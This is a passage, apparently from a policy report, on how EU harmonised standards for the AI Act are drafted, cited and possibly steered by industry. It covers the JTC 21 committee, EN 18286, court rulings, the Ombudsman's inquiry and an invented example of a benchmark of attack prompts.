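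When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and the request. If it passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. The Commission maintains that it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. This gives the committee a lot of freedom when a duty is vague. A demanding accuracy test and a lenient one might both be "appropriate". Officials would reject a draft with no test, but they might have no ground for rejecting the lenient one.

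After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. A rival firm or a consumer group has to persuade a member state or the Parliament to object.

### Why a cited standard counts as EU law

The legal status of these standards comes from a dispute over crushed stone. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought the stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. It contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The stone was supposed to meet a European standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard even though a private body, CEN, had written it.

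In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised the work, and the standard had legal effects once its reference appeared in the Official Journal. The Court also held that the standard didn't bind the Irish judges in deciding what quality the builder was entitled to under its contract.

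The ruling made the Commission responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies. In a 2024 case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the same court held that the public interest required the Commission to disclose cited standards, because people must be able to read the law.

The Commission reads both rulings as applying only once a standard is cited. On that view, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not law, and the public has no special right to see them. This may be a sound reading of the cases, but it gives the public its rights only after the committee has made its choices. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

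Following a cited standard remains voluntary. The maker of the CV software may prove in some other way that it meets the Act, but a firm that follows the standard is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

For some products the advantage is larger. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has followed harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI use that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the system itself. A single missing standard could therefore force such a firm to get an outside assessment, so it has a reason to want the whole set finished, even if some of the texts are imperfect.

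### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete this route. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, says "This standard changes everything", which is a large claim for a standard about a firm's internal procedures.

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality-management system with 13 elements. These include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for testing and managing data, monitoring systems already in use, and reporting serious incidents. An annex to the October 2025 draft matches each element to clauses of the standard. The draft also covers the basic duty to keep technical documentation and the duty to monitor products after sale. It doesn't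 cover Article 17(2), which lets small firms comply in proportion to their size.

Under the annex, a provider gets the presumption for risk management only if its risk-management system complies with Article 9, and JTC 21 hasn't finished the separate standard for that article. The draft also requires procedures to verify and validate each system, but it refers to another unfinished standard for methods of testing accuracy.

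An auditor visiting the maker of the CV software can therefore check that the firm wrote a test procedure, followed it and kept the results. Nothing in EN 18286 would let the auditor conclude that the software ranks applicants accurately enough. The provider also sets its own quality objectives, decides how often to review them, and picks the "clear and measurable criteria" that the draft requires for the review.

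These gaps do not by themselves suggest steering. Article 17 requires firms to have procedures, so a standard for it will consist of procedures. The Commission had to relax its own checklist to cite such a standard. The checklist calls for requirements on the product rather than on a firm's competence or resources, and the draft has clauses on both.

The standard's scope also narrowed between draft and publication. The draft covered any organisation that provides AI systems. The published scope, quoted in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for providers of high-risk systems. It still mentions defining, implementing and maintaining the quality system, but no longer mentions improving it.

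### How international texts reach Europe

JTC 21 can draw on the work of SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, which has been writing standards since 2018. The European bodies often adopt finished international standards. They can also use the Vienna Agreement, a 1991 arrangement between ISO and CEN under which one side drafts a text and both vote on it. In 2022 SC 42 set up a group to look for JTC 21 projects suited to such joint work. Two of the drafts listed in prEN 18286 have joint numbers, one on logging an AI system's operation and one on evaluating software that processes language.

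This gives firms outside Europe a second way to influence European standards. The American national body, ANSI, has no vote in CEN, but it votes in SC 42 and supplied SC 42's chair and committee manager in 2024. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the convenors of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. European bodies supplied more of the convenors of SC 42's joint groups with other committees.

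Europe can also reject an international standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's best-known standard. Published in December 2023, it sets out how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI, and firms can buy certification against it. Many firms would have liked that certificate to also satisfy Article 17, but the Commission found the standard unsuitable because its understanding of risk and the aim of its management system differed from the Act's.

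The definitions of risk help explain the objection. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If the CV software sometimes rejects qualified disabled applicants, a firm looking only at its own objectives might accept this because few applicants would find out. Under the Act, the harm to applicants counts even if it doesn't affect the firm. However, ISO/IEC 42001 also requires firms to assess their systems' effects on people and society.

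In their slides *EN 18286*, made for the British standards body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compared the two standards in more detail. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation, which can choose among many of the listed controls. EN 18286 covers a defined set of AI systems, each of which must comply with the Act throughout its life. They found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matched the Act's duties to report serious incidents or communicate with the authorities, but they rated the overlap as high on leadership, planning, documentation, support and performance reviews. BSI sells certification, so it gains if customers see the new standard as a natural addition to the old one, but the texts of the standards support the comparison.

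The October 2025 European draft still uses parts of the rejected standard. It copies the clause on documenting failures to meet requirements word for word and adapts others, including the passage on reporting concerns. This reuse is sensible because auditors and firms already know the wording. It also means that a firm that helped write the 2023 text influenced parts of the European standard before JTC 21 drafted them.

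The Commission's refusal is good evidence that its check works when a whole standard has the wrong purpose. A borrowed clause is harder to judge because it may fit the Act and still be weaker than the one an independent drafter would have written.

### What is still missing, and the new dates

EN 18286 refers to a set of other standards. The numbers below come from its October 2025 draft, and "pr" marks a standard still in preparation. According to the European Parliament's note, all the others were still in development as of late October 2026.

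| Article | Duty | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Quality of data, including bias | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 |
| 12–14 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |

The missing standards will contain most of what an outsider would call safety requirements. In writing them, JTC 21 will have to decide what counts as a good test or effective human oversight, and firms can still influence all of them.

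The delay in the standards has already helped change the law. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, explained that the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply two or three years after the Act took effect. The 2026 amendment moved the date for sensitive uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. EU legislators cited the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities among their reasons. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that would let a firm satisfy the AI Act and a product law together, which adds to the committees' work.

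Some firms gain from the wait. If a firm puts its CV software on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. The benefit is smaller for software that changes every few months. Still, a firm that can use this exemption loses little if JTC 21 argues for another year.

There is no evidence that any firm slowed the work on purpose. JTC 21 began before the Act was final, had to cover fundamental rights as well as safety, and received substantial criticism from the Commission two months before its first deadline. These could explain the delay by themselves. But the postponement means firms can gain from delay, which will matter if the next deadlines start to slip.

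### Other routes, and the most capable models

The high-risk standards apply according to how an AI system is used, so they reach the most capable models only indirectly. A firm that sells CV software built on a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, has to meet the high-risk requirements. The company that made the model has to give that firm the necessary information and technical access under a written agreement. Meeting these standards would not show whether the model itself could help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developers' control.

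Naderi and colleagues examined whether a provider outside the high-risk category could use EN 18286. They judged about 47% of it usable as it stands and 37% usable with reinterpretation. The other 16%, the part most closely tied to the Act, would not apply. They concluded that such a firm could use the standard as a management tool but not as proof of legal compliance.

Four other routes lead to AI requirements of some kind.

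| Who writes the text | Where a firm can act | Effect under the AI Act | Reach over the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies anywhere in the world | None until Europe adopts a text and the Commission cites it | Covers how any AI company manages itself |
| ETSI | Direct membership | None so far | Security of models against attack |
| NIST, the US standards agency | Public comments, joint projects | None | Voluntary guidance, including on agents |
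| Experts chosen by the Commission, for the code of practice | Comments on drafts, and the decision to sign | Signatories can rely on it, without a presumption of conformity | Written partly for these models |

The Commission didn't address its AI requests to ETSI, the body that companies can join directly. ETSI still published security requirements for AI in 2025, based on a code written by the British government. They deal with threats such as tampering with training data, but a developer could follow them and still release a model with dangerous abilities.

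NIST issues voluntary guidance, such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, though a law or a contract can refer to it. In early 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The initiative's main concerns are security and identity, for example how a bank could tell which agent is using its website and on whose behalf. NIST wants industry to lead, so the companies that build agents are likely to write many of the first drafts. They may not need a committee to set a standard. Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting models to outside tools, in late 2024, and its main competitors adopted it within a year.

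The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safety standard for the most capable systems. Independent experts drafted it, and AI companies, academics and campaign groups commented on successive versions. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and developers that sign it agree to assess risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. But each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk, which it must justify to the Commission. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

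By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It pointed to the code instead, although the 2026 amendment confirmed that a code gives no presumption of conformity. A company satisfied with the code has little reason to want the Commission to request standards. If the Commission does request them, the drafters will probably start from the code. Firms that commented on the code and have since written their own frameworks under it will then know the material better than other committee members.

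## Who writes the European AI standards

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of the people on JTC 21, the committee turning the AI Act's duties into technical standards. In early 2025, a campaign group and the committee itself each tried to work out whom those people represent and reached opposite conclusions.

### Two counts of the same committee

For *Bias baked in*, released in January 2025, the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added a few whom other online sources described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 fell into none of these groups.

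In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. A year later, however, its reply to the Ombudsman cited a questionnaire, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

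| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Committee questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | March 2025 |
| People covered | 143 who appear online as members | Working-group experts who answered |
| Who chose the categories | The Observatory's researchers | Probably the experts themselves |
| Result | 55% from companies and consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
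| Where the results are | Public | The committee's internal platform |

Both results could be true of the same people. Suppose everyone on the Observatory's list had answered the questionnaire, and the 29 others all counted as public authorities or independents. Companies and consultancies would have 78 people and everyone else 65. If seven of the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, companies and consultancies would have 71 and everyone else 72.

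A self-employed consultant can tick that box in good faith. The Observatory also made an assumption in counting all 24 with industry, since some may work for a ministry. But the IEEE's 802.20 group is a reason for caution, because seven people listed as voters under consultancies' names later declared an affiliation with Qualcomm. JTC 21's consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had several representatives, whose clients are unknown.

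The samples differ as well. In January 2025 the Commission said the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the LinkedIn search missed at least 57. If the committee had exactly 200 members and fewer than 22 of the missing 57 came from companies and consultancies, those two groups together would be a minority. The Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. That seems too confident, because consultants use LinkedIn to find clients and a seat on JTC 21 helps attract them.

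The questionnaire is probably biased in the opposite direction, because a trade-union representative chairs the task group that ran it and members who care about inclusiveness had the most reason to reply. The Commission did not give the Ombudsman the number of replies or the share in each category, so "more than half" could mean 51% of a small group.

The committee's size depends on who counts as a member. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 9* (2025) reports that over 160 people attended the May 2025 plenary in Stavanger, including those who joined online. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* gives more than 300 experts for the same meeting, plus over 1,000 in the national committees that shadow JTC 21.

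The committee can't settle the argument from its membership list, which gives each expert's name, contact details and the national standards body that appointed them, but not their employer. The contact details often include a work e-mail address, so a member could probably identify many of the employers in an afternoon. Outsiders can't see the list.

### Who does the work and who votes

A head count gives equal weight to members who skim the minutes and members who write the clauses. If half of 200 members came from industry and gave five days a month each, while the other half could spare one, industry would supply 83% of the hours. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about 20 people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. In 3GPP, too, a small share of the member firms does much of the drafting.

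Of the 54 company representatives on JTC 21, more than half worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, roughly as many as came from civil society, so American technology companies don't dominate the committee in numbers. Some press figures were a little high. Euronews (2025) reported at least three Google representatives, whereas the Observatory had found one current Google employee and two recent former employees.

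Large firms stand out more in the posts they hold. According to the Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those ISO/IEC texts listed an editor, and six of the editors were company employees, including two from Microsoft. One Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission later found unsuitable, and was also the JTC 21 editor for that subject. But a representative of Small Business Standards (SBS), the EU-funded body for small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

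Only the national delegations vote, and civil society has the least representation in the committees that instruct them. The Observatory looked at three of these committees that publish their membership. Civil society made up about 4% of members in France and 2 of 89 in Britain, while industry held 30 of the 52 places in the Netherlands. Civil society's 9% share of the JTC 21 sample therefore overstates its influence on the ballots. The consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part directly cannot vote.

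Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, so Microsoft doesn't gain three votes, but it does have people in the room with time, standing and a reason to speak. One JTC 21 expert said a delegate can abstain in a way that "gets everyone else to object".

Microsoft also lent its Dublin office for the February 2024 plenary, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that national bodies take turns to host and that the plenary after Dublin met at a university in Bath. Providing a free meeting room is unlikely to change the text of a standard.

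### What members described

The Observatory interviewed more than ten people who work on European AI standards. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and say much the same thing, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". The expert was speaking about AI standardisation in general, so this may not have happened in JTC 21. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described a milder case on the record, in which a company's expert defended a comment from a colleague in another country's delegation.

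A company with branches in several EU countries can put several people on the same committee by joining the national body in each country, and the membership fees are a minor expense for a multinational. Interviewees suggested that some companies hire consultants in countries where they have no office. In meetings, the other members hear only a speaker's name and country, so seven colleagues can look like seven national opinions. That impression matters because the committee works by consensus, without counting votes.

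According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, the group begins a first draft by asking for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy on the subject can send it in. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company will have to change. The policy may still be the best text available, especially if nobody else has written one.

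Several of the strongest quotations are anonymous, and the Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, chose which ones to print. Sebastian Hallensleben's comments are harder to dismiss because he is named and chaired JTC 21 at the time. He told the Observatory that global companies want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

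One interviewed expert, who was active in both JTC 21 and SC 42, described a "big push" from large American technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as Europe's quality-management standard. The push failed, and JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required. The same expert said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until the issue came up in JTC 21.

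Two committees with different memberships considered the same clause, and comparing them can reveal steering. Interviewees described SC 42 as made up almost entirely of large technology companies and JTC 21 as more diverse. JTC 21 objected to the clause. But it was also working under a law with its own definition of risk, and the Commission could refuse the result. Those two constraints might have led JTC 21 to object even if its members had been the same as SC 42's.

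The dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large firms wanted the delay because it kept the work at ISO for longer. None offered evidence that the delay was deliberate, and a real disagreement about whether the standard fitted the law would also have taken time.

### Where small companies stand

Most of the European companies the Observatory found on JTC 21 had one representative. A small software firm usually has none and depends on its national committee or on SBS. In *Proposal of the Annex III*, a joint paper on reforming CEN and CENELEC, SBS and the three other EU-funded organisations distinguish access from "effective participation". A small firm is free to join but may not have anyone with time to read the drafts.

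The European Commission lists its average annual support for these organisations, which covers all their work on standards and not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

That comes to about €4.2 million a year for all four. By Leiponen's estimate, a large firm could spend millions a year on each wireless standards organisation it belonged to. A Commission evaluation found that the grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with long projects and have too few people who know the procedures. An expert from another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the committee's documents.

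Small firms may welcome a lenient standard, as large companies do. But complying with a quality-management standard costs a small firm almost as much as a large one, so a long list of procedures is hardest on small firms. They also gain more from a clear standard, since they are less likely to have lawyers who can argue that some other method satisfies the Act.

SBS held the convenorship of the working group, but the October 2025 draft on quality management left out the article that lets small firms comply in proportion to their size. Convenors are supposed to be neutral, and there may have been legal reasons for the omission. Still, it is a reason not to equate holding a post with controlling the text.

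### Six drafts go to a small group

In October 2025, after their deadline had passed, CEN and CENELEC gave six delayed drafts to a small group of experts to finish. The practical argument for this is that a dozen people who know the subject can usually settle a text faster than a working group spread over 20 countries, and that very few people were writing the standards anyway.

Moving the writing into a small group mainly hurts members without a vote, such as consumer groups and unions, because it shortens the stage at which argument counts most. In the working group, they can influence a draft by arguing until the others accept a change. Once the draft goes to a ballot, they have to persuade national committees in which they are barely present.

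The small group's influence depends on who sits in it and on whether the working groups can reopen its text. People who can only suggest changes to a finished clause are in a weaker position than those who helped write it, because they have to find support for each change. ECOS (2025), the environmental coalition among the four funded organisations, addressed the general issue that December in its comments on reforming the EU's standards system. It accepted that the present procedures take too long, but argued that a preparatory draft should be only a starting point for discussion and should not become the working draft unless all the stakeholders involved agree.

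JTC 21 was due to hold a plenary in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Commission officials at the meeting repeated how little time was left. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) noted that some non-profit experts, including representatives of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, attended as members of national delegations. Campaigners who join a delegation have a say in their country's position, but they then have to speak for that country.

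### What the public can read

People outside the committee can't check any of this, because CEN and CENELEC don't release its minutes and working documents. The main legal challenge to secrecy in standards, the Public.Resource.Org case, was about finished texts. Public.Resource.Org and another group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused because it said disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the bodies that sell the standards.

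In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the two groups. EU rules on access to documents let the Commission withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the Court found that there was one. Readers may still have to request the text. One lawyer requested a list of standards for clients in May 2024 and applied again that November. The Commission answered the second application in 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

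The Court didn't say whether the same public interest extends to the minutes, agendas and participant lists behind a standard. The Commission says it doesn't, and that it must refuse requests for these documents because releasing them would hurt CEN and CENELEC's business. That argument is stronger for drafts than for participant lists, because CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and a near-final draft can partly substitute for a published standard in a way that a list of participating companies can't.

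CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts what members may reveal about each other. One non-profit expert told the Observatory that the rules were so broad that they prevented even discussing who was on the committee. The Observatory quoted the code's promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence is narrower. It covers the use of information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with prior consent. Some members tag each other on LinkedIn, so they evidently read the rule this way.

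### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not hold them. But in January it had said that the minutes and the names of those present were stored in the committee's online folders, which five officials in the department can open. The Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

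By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to disclose who employs the experts, make consultants name their clients, publish the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which the Ombudsman had examined earlier. Under those rules, agendas and minutes belong in a public register.

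Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. Commission officials had told the Observatory that the Commission was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho said this was difficult to reconcile with recent case law, including the crushed-stone ruling.

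In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission now fully accepted a duty to monitor the process and review the result. It pointed to the officials who attend JTC 21's meetings and to the progress reports that CEN and CENELEC must send it every six months. Those reports must describe how the two bodies have helped small firms and civil society take part. On the balance of participants, the Commission argued that standards need people who know the industry and that companies are their main users. It also noted that all four EU-funded stakeholder organisations follow the work, two of them in leading roles.

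The Commission rejected the expert-group rules mainly because of their clause on conflicts of interest, which requires members to declare that they have none. Applied to JTC 21, the clause would shut out every company that provides AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. The objection has some merit, because a committee without AI developers would probably write tests that nobody could run.

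But most of what the Observatory asked for doesn't depend on that clause. An expert can declare a conflict of interest and stay on the committee, and publishing experts' employers would exclude no one. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It had earlier cited data protection and copyright as well, but neither would prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing the number of experts per employer, without names. That would have settled most of the dispute over the two counts.

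In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for its detailed answers but said that important issues remained. The letter asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the process.

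The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve more of civil society. But she also stressed that procedures for writing measures this important should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so.

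The finding covers only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. It doesn't establish which count of JTC 21 is right or whether any company steered a draft. The Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, though EU institutions followed 78% of them, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). The Commission may be less likely to follow the suggestions in this case, because it would have to persuade CEN and CENELEC to change their habits. It has some leverage, since it helps fund them and writes the requests they work from.

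### Lobbying over the code of practice

The Observatory made a related complaint about the code of practice for general-purpose models. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in drafting it, and the Commission received 430 submissions. But the model developers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in workshops that other stakeholders did not attend. The campaigners concluded that the developers, mostly large American companies, would do most of the work. One non-profit expert called the result "standards-light" and predicted that it would set the tone for any formal standards that followed.

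Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who chaired two of the groups drafting the code, saw the developers' role differently. They argued that the companies, mostly from outside Europe, would have to follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they are "uniquely placed to address". A practical reply to the complaint about the workshops is that only a handful of companies train such models, so drafters have to ask them whether a test is feasible.

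In a private workshop, a company could find out what worried the drafters and respond immediately, which wasn't possible through the 430 written submissions. But the companies had no vote, and independent experts wrote the code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that at least one developer didn't get the code it wanted.

The Observatory published its account in January 2025, six months before the final code, so it is evidence of privileged access but not of its effect on the code. The most important clause to examine would be the one that lets each developer set its own limits on acceptable risk. It suits the companies, but drafters with no stake might have written the same clause, because there is little agreement on where those limits should be. Finding out whether the companies influenced it would require comparing what they asked for in the workshops with what changed between drafts.

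## Which AI safety requirements are most open to steering

JTC 21 still has to write most of the clauses on risk, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and each clause involves several choices. An invented clause for a customer-service chatbot illustrates these: "Before release, the provider shall run the assistant on the reference set of attack prompts, and the assistant shall comply with no more than 5% of them." An attack prompt is a request written to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to make a weapon.

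The drafters of that sentence would have to make six decisions. Firms in the earlier cases used methods of influence that could be applied to each one.

| Choice | In the invented clause | Method that fits | What a firm could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and scope | What counts as an assistant, an attack and complying | Writing the first draft, often at ISO | A product or a kind of harm stays outside the rule |
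| Procedure or result | A 5% limit, and not just a duty to test | Holding out under the consensus rule; turning "shall" into "should" | No redesign |
| Test method | The share of prompts that succeed | Sending engineers with test results | A measure on which its product does well |
| Pass mark | 5% | Trading support; packing a ballot | A line between its score and a rival's |
| Who runs the test | The provider | A friendly official interpretation, as in the boiler case | Control over borderline results |
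| Tools and data | The reference set | Contributing material before the vote | A head start, or fees |

These pairings are inferences, since most of the earlier cases concerned chips, phones and building products. A choice is probably easiest to steer when experts disagree about the right answer and outsiders can't see which firms each answer favours. If so, the choice of test data is the best target for a single firm that wants to beat its rivals. Developers as a group have more to gain from influencing whether a standard requires a procedure or a result, because a clause that requires only a procedure suits all of them.

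### Definitions and scope

The Commission asked JTC 21 to treat accuracy as how well a system does the job its provider designed it for. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that this is broader than the statistical meaning, the share of predictions that are right. Under this definition, the provider's description of the job determines what the test has to measure. The maker of the CV software could say that its product finds the best candidates, or only that it sorts applications by the skills they mention. The claim about skills is much easier to meet, even if employers use the software in the same way.

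Definitions are an attractive target because later documents copy them, as AI standards did with ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 objected. A firm that gets its preferred definition adopted once doesn't have to attend every meeting where another committee applies it.

A narrow definition can also leave out a whole kind of failure. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safes as the remedy. They cite pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. The software had not broken down, and it presumably served its owners well. A company that wanted to keep such behaviour out of the robustness standard could ask the committee to stay close to the Act.

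Some omissions come from the standards bodies' own guidelines rather than from firms. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) reports that ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC guidelines keep legal compliance out of the text of standards. Questions of ethics and fundamental rights tend to end up in technical reports, which contain no requirements.

### A procedure or a result

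JTC 21 has made the most progress on standards about organisations and people. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists only two of the committee's major European Standards as published, the quality-management standard and one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

Bertuzzi's *AI Act standard setters' work needs many fixes* (2025) reports that when the Commission reviewed the drafts in early 2025, it criticised their level of precision and their burden on small businesses. Given what the Commission's checklist asks for, the first criticism probably meant that the drafts were too vague. The second suggests that they contained too much text or too many duties. Drafts can have both faults if they demand a lot of paperwork and few measurable results.

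Gardhouse and colleagues write that the standard sets out general metrics and methods for accuracy but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. The provider picks the metrics, justifies them in its technical documentation and declares the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak gave the example of a standard that requires a set number of steps to find and reduce bias. A company could complete every step and still sell a biased product.

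Industry's public requests are consistent with a preference for procedures. In its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked the Commission to rely on existing industry practice wherever possible and to cut the standards back to what the Act makes mandatory. It also asked for 24 more months before the high-risk rules applied. Legislators later postponed the rules by 16 months for software used in recruitment and similar areas. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the Observatory that "requirements cost industry a lot of money" and blamed technology companies' lobbying for how many ISO/IEC texts remained recommendations. The expert was anonymous, but the cost motive is plausible.

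Even without lobbying, a committee could settle on procedures rather than numerical limits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across different uses. The consensus rule also favors procedures, because a firm whose product would miss a numerical limit has a strong reason to object, while hardly any firm's product would fail because of a record-keeping duty.

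The missing threshold is therefore weak evidence of steering in a standard that covers CV-screening software, exam scoring and medical devices, since no single number would make sense for all of them. It would be stronger evidence in a standard for one task. JTC 21 is preparing two task-specific documents related to accuracy, on computer vision and language, but both are technical reports rather than standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that these will settle the questions of value either.

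### What the test counts

Even a numerical requirement depends on what the test counts. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues begin with a skin-cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". An app could reach that figure without detecting any melanomas. If 20 people in 10,000 have a melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 9,980 times, or 99.8%. A better app that finds 18 of the 20 melanomas but wrongly alarms 200 healthy people is right only 9,798 times, or about 98%, so it would score lower under a requirement that counted correct answers.

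Recall, the share of real cancers that an app finds, is 90% for the useful app and zero for the other. The useful app's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is 8%, which makes it look poor. Developers often combine recall and precision into a single score, and existing standards recommend some of these scores. The weights in the score determine how many false alarms count as much as one missed cancer, and a reader who sees only the total can't easily work out that number.

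A firm that has tested its product knows which measure favors that product before the committee chooses one. It can argue for that measure with honest data and a credible technical reason. Other members would have to test their products on several measures to notice the advantage.

The chatbot clause has a similar weakness. An assistant that refused every request would comply with 0% of the attack prompts and pass. No company would sell such an assistant, but the test still favours one that refuses many legitimate customer requests. The test also gives a request for an insulting poem the same weight as a request for a bomb recipe.

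The people in the test data matter as much as the measure. Developers usually try to include women and ethnic groups in the same proportions as in the population. This becomes difficult with several characteristics, so a developer may match each one separately. For example, a test set of 100 people could include 50 women and 20 Black people but no Black women. The test set would look balanced, but it could not show how well the system works for Black women.

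### An invented benchmark

In this invented example, Firm A helped choose the public set of attack prompts, and its model complies with 3% of them. Firm B had no part in the choice, and its model complies with 7%. On new prompts that neither firm has seen, A's model complies with 12% and B's with 8%. The table shows which firms would pass under different drafts of the clause.

| Prompts in the test | A complies with | B complies with | 5% pass mark | 10% pass mark |
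|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public | 3% | 7% | Only A passes | Both pass |
| Half public, half fresh | 7.5% | 7.5% | Neither passes | Both pass |
| All fresh | 12% | 8% | Neither passes | Only B passes |

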